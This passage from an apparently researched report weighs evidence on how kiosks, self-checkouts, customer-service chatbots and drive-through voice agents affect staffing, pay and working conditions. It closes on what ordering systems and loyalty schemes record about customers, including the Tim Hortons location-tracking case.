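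Im compared restaurants with equal sales, which leaves out any jobs that kiosks create by bringing in more business. In Im's 2023 figures, sales that were 8.9% higher went with about 0.08 more workers. If kiosks raise sales by that much, Im's estimate of 0.27 fewer workers shrinks to roughly 0.19 fewer. That is close to the Employment Information Service's 0.21, though the match may be luck, since the service counted only serving staff. The correction doesn't explain why the Rural Economic Institute's two figures add up to a small gain of 0.06 jobs per restaurant.

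The kind of restaurant that buys a kiosk has also changed. In 2018, restaurants with unmanned ordering had 8.8 workers on average, against 2.8 at the rest. By 2023 they had 3.7, against 2.9. Im estimates 2.7 fewer workers for 2018 alone, but only about 27 of the 3,000 restaurants surveyed (0.9%) had unmanned ordering that year, too few to support the estimate. Im's margins of error also look too narrow. The analysis weights each year's sample to represent all 800,000 Korean restaurants and bars, and the software probably treated them all as surveyed, because every estimate appears highly significant, even those close to zero.

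None of these analyses can fully rule out that owners bought kiosks because they were already short of staff, which would make kiosks appear to reduce staffing more than they did. Busy owners who are hiring may also buy kiosks, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

### Fewer sales at the till, almost as many cashiers

Shop records avoid some of these problems because researchers can use them to follow the same shop over time. *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses daily sales data from a Korean chain of 20 office-supply shops from January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the shops installed self-checkouts during that time. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the number of sales at their staffed tills fell by 15.9% and the number of cashiers by 4.1%, relative to the other 17 shops. Shops averaged 2.6 cashiers a day, so the fall in staffing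 is equivalent to one fewer cashier on about one day in nine.

Kim and colleagues interpret this result inconsistently, reporting fewer cashiers in their abstract but stable staffing in their introduction and conclusion. Their additional checks are also inconclusive. The fall disappeared when they matched the adopting shops one-to-one with similar ones, but was around 3% when they used two, three or four matches. The estimates look precise because they are based on more than 13,000 daily observations, but only three shops made the change, so one manager rewriting a rota could produce most of a 4% fall.

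The study's staffing measure is the number of employees who rang up a sale that day. It leaves out a cashier who has moved to the shop floor, even though the shop still employs her, and it doesn't register a shift cut from eight hours to four. It therefore shows how many people worked the tills but is a poor guide to the payroll. The study does show slack at the tills, because customers moved to the machines faster than cashiers left and each cashier handled about 10% fewer sales.

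Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, studied tills in a Singapore supermarket group where cashiers still scanned and packed the goods but customers paid at a machine. They had store managers in four shops rotate cashiers daily between these tills and ordinary ones for 38 days, and analysed 152,000 transactions by 38 cashiers. The same cashier scanned 10.9% faster when she didn't have to take payment.

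They attribute this to the effort of juggling scanning and payment. At the ordinary tills, a cashier who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to handle payment. Removing one task made the other easier, and cashiers who had been slow gained the most.

An ordinary till took 0.532 minutes to scan and pack each customer's goods and 0.126 minutes to take payment, so it could serve 1.52 customers a minute. Without payment and with faster scanning, each customer took 0.474 minutes, so the till could serve 2.11 a minute. The number of customers each till actually served per hour rose by less, about 21%, which would let the shop serve the same number of customers with about 17% fewer till hours.

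Gong and Png didn't measure whether the group later employed fewer people, but it had reasons not to reduce its staff. Singapore had tightened its limits on foreign workers from 2010, the group already employed as many as its quota allowed, and it introduced the new tills in 2015 partly to attract local people to the job. Cashiers who weren't needed at a till packed bags or stocked shelves.

### The work that remains

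The new tills also seem to have made the job more pleasant. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers*, a study of a supermarket chain's change to the same format, estimates from hypothetical job choices that cashiers valued it at 1.5% to 7.3% of their wages. Their heart rates were 3.5% lower. Cashiers at converted shops liked the design more than those at unconverted ones, perhaps because they came to like it with experience or because those who disliked it had left.

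Self-checkout splits the job in nearly the opposite way, with customers taking over the routine part and employees keeping the exceptions. Cashiers told Moradi and colleagues that almost every conversation at the machines begins with a problem, such as a frozen screen or a suspected theft, and that several customers may need help at once. Work at the ordinary tills changes too, because they get the full trolleys while managers still time the cashiers.

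Attendants found ways to cope with the friction. Some blamed the machine, so that they and the customer could be annoyed at it together. Others were conspicuously helpful as a polite way to watch a customer. The work wasn't always harder. Several interviewees liked the quiet spells between rushes, some found standing and watching easier than scanning, and others were bored. Moradi and colleagues note that they spoke mostly to people who still had cashiering jobs, which leaves out workers the machines had displaced or driven away.

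*Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, a Shift Project report based on a much larger survey, suggests that staff are under more pressure in workplaces with self-checkout. The survey covered 14,778 hourly workers at large American retail and food companies. Of those whose workplace had self-checkout, 29% said there were "always" too few people to get the work done, compared with 23% of the others. The shares who said "always" or "often" were 61% and 52%. Workers with self-checkout were also 12% more likely to report frequent bullying by customers.

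Understaffing is a more useful measure than headcount here, because a shop can employ fewer people and still have enough of them if the machines do the work. But the machines may not have caused the shortage. The researchers adjusted for workers' age, education, pay, scheduling and other characteristics, but the adjustments they list don't include the company. Only 3% of workers at Trader Joe's described their shop as always understaffed, against 45% at Target and 47% at the pharmacy chain CVS. Companies that run their shops on thin staffing may also be more likely to buy self-checkouts, which could explain the six-point gap between shops with and without them. The Shift Project recruited its respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may attract people with grievances, but this would create the gap only if the advertisements attracted more of them from shops with self-checkout.

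Evidence from the retailers' side supports the cashiers' account. The Grocer describes a study of self-checkout supervisors in which almost all thought the best way to reduce losses at the machines was to put more staff on them. The study attributes the problem to many retailers setting staffing levels at the minimum needed to make self-checkout workable. ECR Retail Loss, which published the study, calls for supervisors to have a manageable workload in *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout*. Self-checkout is less of a strain when a shop keeps enough staff to run it, but it then saves less money.

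### Redeployment, and the hire that never happens

Kiosk sellers and many of the businesses that buy kiosks say the machines move staff to other work, such as cooking or packing app orders for delivery, instead of replacing them. This is plausible because a restaurant that takes orders faster has to cook faster too. Sam Zietz, chief executive of the kiosk company Grubbrr, told Restaurant Dive that the technology mainly reallocates labour and raises the average bill by 12% to 22%. Better evidence comes from the chain Dave's Hot Chicken, which tested kiosks in California and found no significant saving in labour.

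Korean data partly support the argument. Restaurants that introduced tablets had fewer serving staff and more cooks. Restaurants with kiosks had fewer temporary jobs and more permanent ones, with a net loss of about 0.07 jobs, a third of the 0.21 lost in sales and serving. If both sets of figures cover the whole restaurant, about two thirds of the lost sales and serving jobs were offset by new jobs elsewhere in the restaurant. Moradi and colleagues also spoke to a cashier at a petrol-station shop who said the machines gave her more time to make drinks and stock shelves.

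Restaurant Dive also points out that American restaurant employment grew from 10.5 million to 12.3 million in the ten years after the bakery-café chain Panera introduced kiosks widely. This is weak evidence about the effect of kiosks, because restaurants might have added more or fewer jobs without them.

The more serious difficulty is that a business can reduce its staff without moving or dismissing anyone. Retail and restaurant workers leave often, and an owner can buy a kiosk instead of replacing someone who leaves. The remaining staff keep their jobs, but someone who would have been hired loses out without ever hearing of the job.

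Two of the cashiers' stories show how this happens. When the third employee at a small shop on a military base retired, the manager asked for a replacement and got a self-checkout machine. His general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." A manager at a health-food chain said that head office cut the budget for till staff after the machines arrived, but nobody noticed because the shop had never found enough people to hire. The machine at the military shop replaced a job, while those at the health-food shop covered vacancies it couldn't fill at the wage on offer. Without the machines, though, the chain might have had to raise the wage.

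Kiosks can't explain much of the fall in staffing at Korean food and lodging businesses. Over five years, the number of these businesses rose by 12.9% while the number of people working in them fell by 4.3%, according to Asia Business Daily's *95,000 Decrease in Accommodation and Food Service Workers Over 5 Years*. That is 15% fewer workers per business, and an official at Statistics Korea linked the fall to owners using kiosks to save on labour. But even in 2023, only 7.8% of restaurants had unmanned ordering. If each of them had cut 0.57 workers, the largest estimate above for the whole period, the average across all restaurants would have fallen by about 0.04 workers, compared with an actual fall of about 0.4. The pandemic, which kept customers away from restaurants in the same years, is a far likelier cause.

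A difference-in-differences study could detect vacancies that shops leave unfilled after installing machines, because shops without machines would keep filling theirs. It would need each shop's total paid hours for at least a year before and after installation, from a chain that installed machines in some shops well before others. Large chains already have these records. Kim and colleagues came closest to such a study, but they had three shops that installed machines and counted only the staff at the tills.

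### Wage floors

When the minimum wage rises, a kiosk has to save fewer hours of work to pay for itself. Suppose one costs a restaurant $500 a month, including software and repairs. It breaks even by saving about 31 hours of work a month at $16 an hour, but only 25 at $20. California raised the minimum wage for large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 in April 2024, and Zietz, who sells kiosks, said the increase turned them from "a nice-to-have to a need-to-have overnight".

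*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the state's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers had reduced jobs at its limited-service restaurants by about 3.5% after two years. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds that the law had an effect on employment close to zero, raised pay by about 7% and sharply reduced the number of workers leaving.

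Kiosks are only one of the responses to higher wages that could contribute to any fall in jobs. Dube's pay figure also suggests that restaurants had less incentive to install kiosks than the rise in the minimum wage implies. The minimum rose by 25%, but average pay rose by only 7%, presumably because many workers already earned more than $16. A 7% increase lowers the break-even point in the example from 31 hours to 29. Fewer workers also left, which gave restaurants fewer chances to shrink by leaving posts empty.

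Businesses also install the machines for reasons other than minimum wages. In the Korean survey, 55% to 76% of owners, depending on the device, gave labour costs as their main reason, and the rest cited reasons such as shorter queues and more accurate accounts. The Singapore supermarkets were responding to a quota on foreign workers. Kiosks also tend to raise the average bill, so they may pay for themselves even where wages are low.

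### The evidence on each kind of change

The evidence suggests that kiosks slightly reduce the number of people who take orders and payments, by perhaps one job for every five Korean restaurants that install one. Estimates of the effect on restaurants' total staff range from a loss of about half a worker to a slight gain. Both effects are much smaller than at American petrol stations, where self-service cut the number of attendants by a quarter, probably because restaurants can move people to the kitchen and petrol stations often had no comparable work for them. There is too little data on shops with self-checkout to give a figure.

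The biggest gap in the research is that nobody has published a good comparison of total paid hours before and after installation. Paid hours are the closest measure of what a deployer saves and what its staff lose. Judging by the Korean figures, hours may fall by less than headcount because the remaining staff work longer.

The two Korean institutes contradict each other on the mix of jobs, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that kiosks replace permanent staff with temporary staff, or the reverse. Asia Business Daily's *Recovery Trend in the Food Service Employment Market* reports that temporary and daily workers led the recovery in Korean restaurant jobs after the pandemic. Researchers who don't account for this trend could mistake it for an effect of kiosks.

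The evidence that kiosks reduce pay comes from part-time workers in Yoon's study, who earned less per month but may have worked fewer days. Deployers can reasonably tell staff that their monthly income could fall, but there is no good evidence that kiosks lower hourly wages.

The change in employees' work is the best supported of the five, since interviews, a large survey and a field experiment all found such a change. Whether the job gets easier or harder depends on which task the customer takes over and how many employees the business keeps. It got easier for cashiers in Singapore who stopped handling money, but it is harder for an attendant who runs six self-checkouts alone on a Saturday.

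## What happens to staff when a chatbot or voice system answers first?

Kiosks and self-checkouts hand the cashier's job to the customer. A chatbot or voice agent can also do some of the work itself, such as looking up an order, explaining a charge or issuing a refund, so it could save a business more labour than a kiosk. The saving depends on what happens to each contact, the industry's term for a single call, chat or message from a customer.

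A contact starts when the customer types or speaks to the program, which tries to match her request to something it can do. It may answer from the company's help pages or her account records, or carry out the request. The program passes her to an employee if it finds no match, if the company reserves that kind of problem for people, or if she asks for an employee and the company allows it. She then joins a queue, and the employee may or may not see what she told the program. If she never reaches an employee, the company counts the contact as contained. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end this way, whether or not the program solved the problem, so it includes customers who gave up.

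### From 60% contained to 35% fewer hours

Suppose a company's staff handle 10,000 contacts a month at 8 minutes each, which is 1,333 hours of work. A bot then begins to answer first and handles 60% of contacts without an employee. Staff hours fall by 35%, to 867, rather than by 60%, because a fifth of the 6,000 customers the bot handled come back with the same problem and reach an employee. Staff therefore handle 5,200 contacts instead of 4,000. Those contacts also take longer, 10 minutes on average, because the bot took the easy ones.

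In general, the fall in staff hours is

fall = 1 − (1 − c + c × r) × (t₁ / t₀)

where c is the containment rate, r is the share of contained customers who come back, and t₀ and t₁ are the minutes an employee spends on each contact before and after. In the example this is 1 − (0.4 + 0.12) × (10/8) = 0.35. The result is very sensitive to how many people come back.

| With 60% of contacts contained | Staff hours | Change |
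|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes back, the rest still take 8 minutes | 533 | −60% |
| A fifth come back, contacts take 8 minutes | 693 | −48% |
| A fifth come back, contacts take 10 minutes | 867 | −35% |
| Half come back, contacts take 10 minutes | 1,167 | −13% |
| Two thirds come back, contacts take 10 minutes | 1,333 | none |

The average can rise from 8 minutes to 10 even if employees work as fast as before. If hard contacts always took 10 minutes and easy ones 6 minutes 40 seconds, the old average was 8, and the bot raised it by removing the easy ones. But an employee whose manager still holds her to the 8-minute target now appears to take 25% too long. She has also lost the short, simple contacts that used to come between the difficult ones.

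Customers spend 3 minutes each with the bot, or 500 hours in all. Adding the 867 hours they spend with staff gives 1,367 hours of talking and typing, up from 1,333 before, even though the company's paid hours fall by 467. Customers may still be better off, since these totals exclude time in the queue, which a bot can shorten a great deal, and the bot also answers at midnight. If those who come back have to go through the bot again, they spend another 60 hours on it.

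Some customers give up after the chatbot fails to solve their problem. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues described earlier, chatbots had resolved about 40% of requests at best. If the bot in the example solves 40% of contacts and contains 60%, then 2,000 people leave without a solution, of whom 1,200 return and 800 give up. Those 800 take up no staff time and raise the company's containment rate, so a manager judged on containment has a reason to make the bot hard to get past. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, argues that customer-service teams often rely too heavily on measures like this one, and that customers get worse service once improving the measure becomes the strategy.

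### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has published more about its chatbot than most companies. In February 2024 it announced that the bot, which uses OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents on average before the launch. The work of 700 agents is 23% of 3,000, although the bot handled two thirds of the chats. Some customers presumably phone or write instead, and the bot probably got the shorter chats, so the gap between the two figures is about what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

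Klarna's conversion of chats into agents is rough. At launch, it equated 2.3 million chats a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 each. About a year later, according to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the bot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 each. Klarna may count errands differently from chats, or the bot may have moved on to harder work. "The equivalent of 700 agents" is an estimate of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

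Mitchell reports that Siemiatkowski has since said nobody at Klarna lost a job to the bot. That may well be true, because the agents worked for outside contractors. Klarna bought less of their time, and the contractors could have moved them to other clients or let them go without changing Klarna's own payroll.

Klarna's payroll did shrink, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. When the company filed to sell shares to the public, it attributed the fall partly to AI, according to Banking Dive. But the chatbot can't have caused the 2023 drop, because Klarna only announced it in February 2024, and it can have caused little of the 2024 drop, because the people it replaced weren't on the payroll. Klarna had also stopped hiring in October 2023 and wasn't replacing most people who left. Siemiatkowski says Klarna laid off about 800 people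 in 2022 because investors had turned cautious, and that none of them were customer-service agents.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it set up its customer service, and that quality had suffered. A spokesperson told CX Dive that Klarna wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. It began a pilot in which remote workers would take on service work when it suited them, much as Uber drivers do. Headlines described a retreat from AI, but Siemiatkowski disputes this and says the bot was getting more work while people took the higher-end conversations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, except for freelance service agents.

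The evidence favours his account, since the bot was still handling two thirds of enquiries after the supposed retreat. Klarna did change who would handle the rest, as one aim of the pilot was to replace the thousands of agents it used through contractors. By February 2026 it was recruiting its keenest customers for paid part-time work answering other customers' questions, and Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores had risen sharply. He also expected Klarna's staff to fall from over 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030, mostly because it wouldn't replace people who left.

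### Salesforce's 4,000 and a bank's 45

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". AI agents and people were each handling about 1.5 million customer conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*. Salesforce then told journalists that it had moved hundreds of the employees to other work, such as sales and professional services, which leaves most of the about 4,000 unaccounted for.

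Salesforce also said its support costs had fallen by 17% since around the start of 2025, as Burleigh (2025) reports in Fortune. That is much less than the 44% fall in support staff, perhaps because Salesforce made most of the cuts late in the period or because the AI agents are expensive to run.

Critics doubted the account from the start. A former employee wrote that the company's AI wasn't ready, and others pointed out that its rival ServiceNow had kept its headcount steady while AI handled 75% of its queries. Benioff replied that people found it hard to grasp what was now possible, and that some executives in the industry were talking nonsense. He was also selling the product, since Salesforce offers its AI agents to other companies as Agentforce.

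In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent answers customers by chat, email and phone (Salesforce, 2026). Two months later, it announced its third round of layoffs of the year, cutting 133 jobs in Washington state and San Francisco. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the jobs listed in Washington were mostly in engineering and that the company's notices to the states did not mention AI. However, its chief executive, Benioff, had spent the past year crediting AI for the company's efficiency, so a count of the jobs AI has removed would differ depending on whether it relied on his statements or the notices.

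Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many staff it would need after introducing a voice bot. In July 2025 it said it would make 45 customer-service jobs redundant because the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said that it hadn't adequately considered everything relevant, that the jobs were not redundant, and that the employees could stay, move to other roles or leave.

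The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts that the work amounted to 45 jobs. At 8 minutes each, those calls take 267 hours, which is about seven full-time jobs at 38 hours a week. To fill 45 jobs, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. Agents don't talk for every minute of a shift, so the true figure might be nearer ten jobs, but 45 would be hard to reach. If the union was right that calls were rising, there was no saving.

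### Fewer openings for young workers

These companies chose to talk about AI, and two of them stood to gain from it. Broader data are less dramatic. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and customer service is among the exposed ones.

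They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the others, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

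The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs weren't losing or leaving them any faster than before. A service centre can shrink in the same way as the shops that left posts empty after installing machines. In the worked example, the bot reduces the work from about nine full-time agents to six, so the company need only avoid replacing three agents who leave.

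The economists do not claim that AI caused this. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, as other researchers have also found. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 and is no longer statistically significant. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys.

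However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. There is a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which include most customer-service work, so graduates' troubles are unlikely to fully explain what is happening in call centres. The sample leaves out part-time workers and has relatively few people from shops and restaurants, so it can't show what happens to freelancers like Klarna's or to drive-through crews.

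Two forecasts point the same way but add little evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that the number of US customer service representatives will decline over the decade. According to CMSWire, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, found that these workers are among those most exposed to AI. It also found limited effects on unemployment so far and early signs of slower hiring, especially of young people.

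A bot that helps agents instead of answering first may affect staff differently. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier study of more than 5,000 support agents, led by Brynjolfsson, found that an AI assistant that helped them during conversations raised their hourly output by an average of 14%. With the same number of contacts, a company would need about 12% fewer hours. If cheaper service leads it to offer more service, it might need as many people as before. Fortune leans towards that view, comparing support agents to radiologists, whose numbers in the United States have grown by 10% in a decade despite predictions that AI would replace them. That comparison offers less reassurance about jobs when the bot handles the whole conversation without an agent.

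### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all kinds of work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank's economists also think AI is holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs.

The count includes a job only if a company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason. It misses posts that stay empty and teams that shrink as people leave, and the Stanford economists think most of the adjustment is happening in these ways. It would also miss contracts like Klarna's. On the other hand, it may include layoffs that would have happened anyway, because investors can react better to AI than to falling sales as an explanation. Goldman's separate model of AI's net effect on employment estimated a larger loss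 than the count, about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks American job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the count probably depends on a few large announcements and on how fashionable it is to blame AI. A low month is poor evidence that bots have stopped replacing service staff.

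### Taking orders at the drive-through

Unlike a kiosk, a drive-through voice agent takes over order-taking from the employee without shifting it to the customer. The customer still speaks her order and has extra work only when the machine mishears her.

McDonald's bought two technology firms, combined them into a laboratory and sold it to IBM in 2021, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*. In McDonald's first trial of voice ordering, IBM's system took drive-thru orders at more than 100 restaurants. Customers filmed it repeatedly adding chicken nuggets to a bill, putting ketchup and butter with ice cream, and picking up orders from neighbouring cars. McDonald's decided to switch it off by 26 July 2024. According to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, IBM called its technology fast and accurate even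 in demanding conditions. McDonald's declined to discuss accuracy, but said the trial had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future.

McDonald's is testing a voice ordering system called Archy with Google in five restaurants and hasn't set a date for a wider launch. The company says the broader ArchIQ system will also streamline the kitchen and spare its crew unnecessary work, according to The Washington Times (2026). A Restaurant Business columnist notes that voice ordering appeals to chains because it replaces a task that an employee now does and because the bot always suggests an extra item, which raises the average bill. The columnist also warns McDonald's that replacing order-takers could look like taking jobs, even if that isn't the aim.

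There is almost no evidence about staffing at these restaurants. The trials have mostly produced results on accuracy, which doesn't directly determine how many staff a restaurant needs. Suppose 60 cars an hour come through, each order takes half a minute of talking, and the bot completes 90% without help, the rate one franchise owner reported. That frees 27 minutes of employees' time an hour, but the other six orders can need help at any moment, so somebody has to keep a headset on. At many restaurants that person already takes payments or pours drinks while listening, and the bot would reduce the interruptions. The restaurant could then serve more cars with the same crew, or run a quiet shift with one person fewer.

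### A headset that counts "thank you"

Voice technology can also change the work of employees who keep their jobs. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the chain was testing headsets in 500 American restaurants with a voice assistant called Patty, built on OpenAI's models. Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item or tell it to take a sold-out one off the digital menus. It alerts the manager when the drinks machine runs low or when a customer scans a code to report a dirty bathroom.

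It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Burger King said this was a way to coach teams and recognise good service, and wasn't "about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". It said the words were one of many signals. The company planned to offer the wider platform to all its American restaurants by the end of the year.

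Even if Burger King keeps to that, a count of polite words is a rough measure of friendliness. An employee who mumbles "thank you" forty times an hour may score higher than one who jokes with regulars. Managers also know who was on the headset at what time, so when only two people are on shift, they can easily turn a team figure into a figure for one person.

Patty shows how monitoring can arrive alongside an order-taking bot, though it isn't one itself. A restaurant that wants a machine to take orders needs software that listens at the speaker, and software that can understand the customer can also understand the employee. Levy and Barocas describe the same pattern in shops, where managers use customer data to monitor staff. Containment can also lower employees' scores. If a bot takes the easy orders and employees hear only from customers it has failed, their conversations will be longer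 and less cheerful, and their scores will fall even though they are doing nothing differently.

### Workers behind the automatic voice

Some of the labour that seems to disappear has only moved to remote workers, a form of the pseudo-automation described earlier. The deployer's local staff hours can then fall just as they would with real automation.

The case with an official finding is Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to American drive-through chains. Presto had advertised that restaurant staff didn't need to step in on more than 95% of its orders. In late 2023 it disclosed that agents outside the restaurant, in countries such as the Philippines, were helping with over 70% of them. Both figures could be true, because the remote agents weren't restaurant staff. A restaurant owner who wanted to save labour at the window might not have cared about the difference, but an investor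 who thought the software ran without paid workers would have.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell American investors, found that Presto had misled them by claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders needed human help. For a time, Presto had also failed to disclose that the speech recognition belonged to another company. The commission ordered Presto to stop but imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The action protected shareholders but didn't address the customers who thought they were talking to a machine or the agents who were listening to them.

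The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out shops is less settled. In these shops, cameras and shelf sensors track what shoppers take so that they can be charged when they leave. *The Information* reported about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 50. Amazon called the report inaccurate and said that, apart from labelling data, people checked only the small minority of visits in which the system couldn't be confident about a purchase. In April 2024 the company announced that its large Amazon Fresh supermarkets in the US would replace the technology with trolleys that scan goods. It kept the technology in smaller shops and continued selling it to other retailers.

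The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "review" in the first covered both kinds of work, which affect staffing very differently. Someone who decides what goes on a shopper's bill is doing a cashier's job from a distance, so the shop needs more of these people as it gets busier. Amazon should need fewer people to label past footage as the system they are helping to build improves. Without a count of how many sales each group handled, we can't tell how much of the cashier's work the shops had automated.

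Customers can see that a remote cashier is a person. In 2024 a few New York restaurants, including the fried-chicken shop Sansan Chicken, had a woman in the Philippines greet customers from a screen by the till and help them order. She worked for a start-up called Happy Cashier, and the reported pay was about $3 an hour, while the city's minimum wage was $16. The company's founder, Chi Zhang, said this was well above what similar jobs paid in the Philippines. He also said the service could help small restaurants survive high rents and wages, since one person could watch several shops in quiet periods and handle phone calls and delivery orders between customers.

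Customers could see her face, so they knew a person was serving them, and they did no more work than at an ordinary till. The local cashier's job still disappeared. New York's labour department said the state's minimum wage covers only people physically in the state while they work.

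## What do these systems record, and what is it used for?

However the customer orders her fries, coffee and cheeseburger without onions, the restaurant has to log the items, the time and the payment to cook the meal and balance its accounts. Depending on the system, it may also be able to log that she looked at a chicken burger before deciding against it, turned down a larger drink, or later complained that the coffee was cold.

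| What the system can log | Counter | Kiosk | Ordering app | Chatbot or voice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, time and payment | All three | All three | All three | All three if it takes the order |
| Hesitations and abandoned choices | Almost nothing | Every tap and its timing, including the chicken burger and the larger drink | The same, plus visits that end without an order | Pauses, rephrased requests, sometimes text she typed and deleted |
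| Device | Her card, or the phone she pays with | The same | Phone model, language, account | Browser and internet address, or phone number |
| Location | The restaurant | The restaurant | The restaurant, plus her phone's position if she allows it | A rough guess from her internet address |
| Voice | Only with a microphone at the counter | Only with voice ordering | Only with voice ordering | A voice agent can record or transcribe all of it |
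| Face | Security cameras | Security cameras, or a camera in the kiosk | Normally nothing | Normally nothing |
| Complaint in her own words | Whatever the staff write down | Usually a rating at most | Reviews and support messages | The whole conversation |

Software can indefinitely store details that a cashier might notice but would soon forget, such as a customer hesitating over the chicken burger. The most detailed official account of this kind of logging is FTC (2025), a set of research summaries by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law. The agency had ordered eight companies that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools to hand over documents, and the summaries draw on replies from six, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Some of the tools could log how far a shopper scrolled down a web page, which product name she highlighted with the mouse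 and how much of a video she watched. What she did at a touchscreen kiosk in a shop could affect the promotions she received weeks or months later.

### How a phone number joins the records

On Monday a customer pays by card at the counter. On Wednesday she uses the kiosk, types in her phone number to collect points and pays with the same card. On Friday she orders through the app, where her account has the same phone number. On Saturday she tells the chatbot about a cold coffee and gives it her order number.

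The customer's phone number identifies her in the loyalty scheme and links Wednesday's order to Friday's. The order number links her complaint to them. The restaurant can often link Monday's order too, because payment firms often give a shop a substitute for the card number that stays the same each time the customer uses the card. Once she has linked that card to her phone number, the restaurant can find purchases she made with it before she joined. It then has a profile of someone who eats near the same office at half past twelve, never takes the larger drink and complained once about coffee.

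A company can add data from other sources to what these systems record. FTC staff described tools that merge records from loyalty schemes, booking systems, customer-support platforms and data brokers (firms that trade in personal data) into one profile per customer, tied to an email address or browser cookie.

McDonald's (2026), the largest restaurant chain, reported nearly 210 million loyalty members who had been active in the last 90 days of 2025, across 70 markets. It sold them almost $37 billion of food that year, about 27% of its total sales of $139 billion. To count those sales, the company must be able to link them to members. Sales to members grew by 20% over the year and the number of active members by 19%, so most of the growth apparently came from adding members rather than from members spending more.

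McDonald's finance chief, Ian Borden, told investors that the average American customer visited 10.5 times in the year before joining its loyalty scheme and 26 times in the year after, according to AlphaStreet's *McDonald's Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The scheme probably didn't cause the whole increase, because people have most reason to join when they have just started coming more often, for instance after taking a job nearby. Borden also didn't explain how the company counted visits before people joined. If it matched their payment cards, it would have missed visits paid for in cash or with another card, making the increase look bigger.

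### The Tim Hortons app

Somebody has to examine a company's software or data to learn what it has actually collected, because a vendor's brochure describes only what a system can collect and a privacy policy describes only what the company reserves the right to collect. Canadian privacy commissioners examined both the software and the data in the case of Tim Hortons, a coffee and doughnut chain.

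The Tim Hortons app, launched in 2017, at first used a phone's location only to find the nearest restaurant and kept no record of it. In May 2019 the company added tracking software from an American firm called Radar. A *National Post* journalist later asked Tim Hortons for the data it held on him, as Canadian law allowed, and found that the app had logged his coordinates more than 2,700 times in under five months, including on holiday in Europe and North Africa. His article appeared in June 2020, and the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones opened an investigation. Their findings are in *Joint investigation into location tracking by the Tim Hortons App* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2022).

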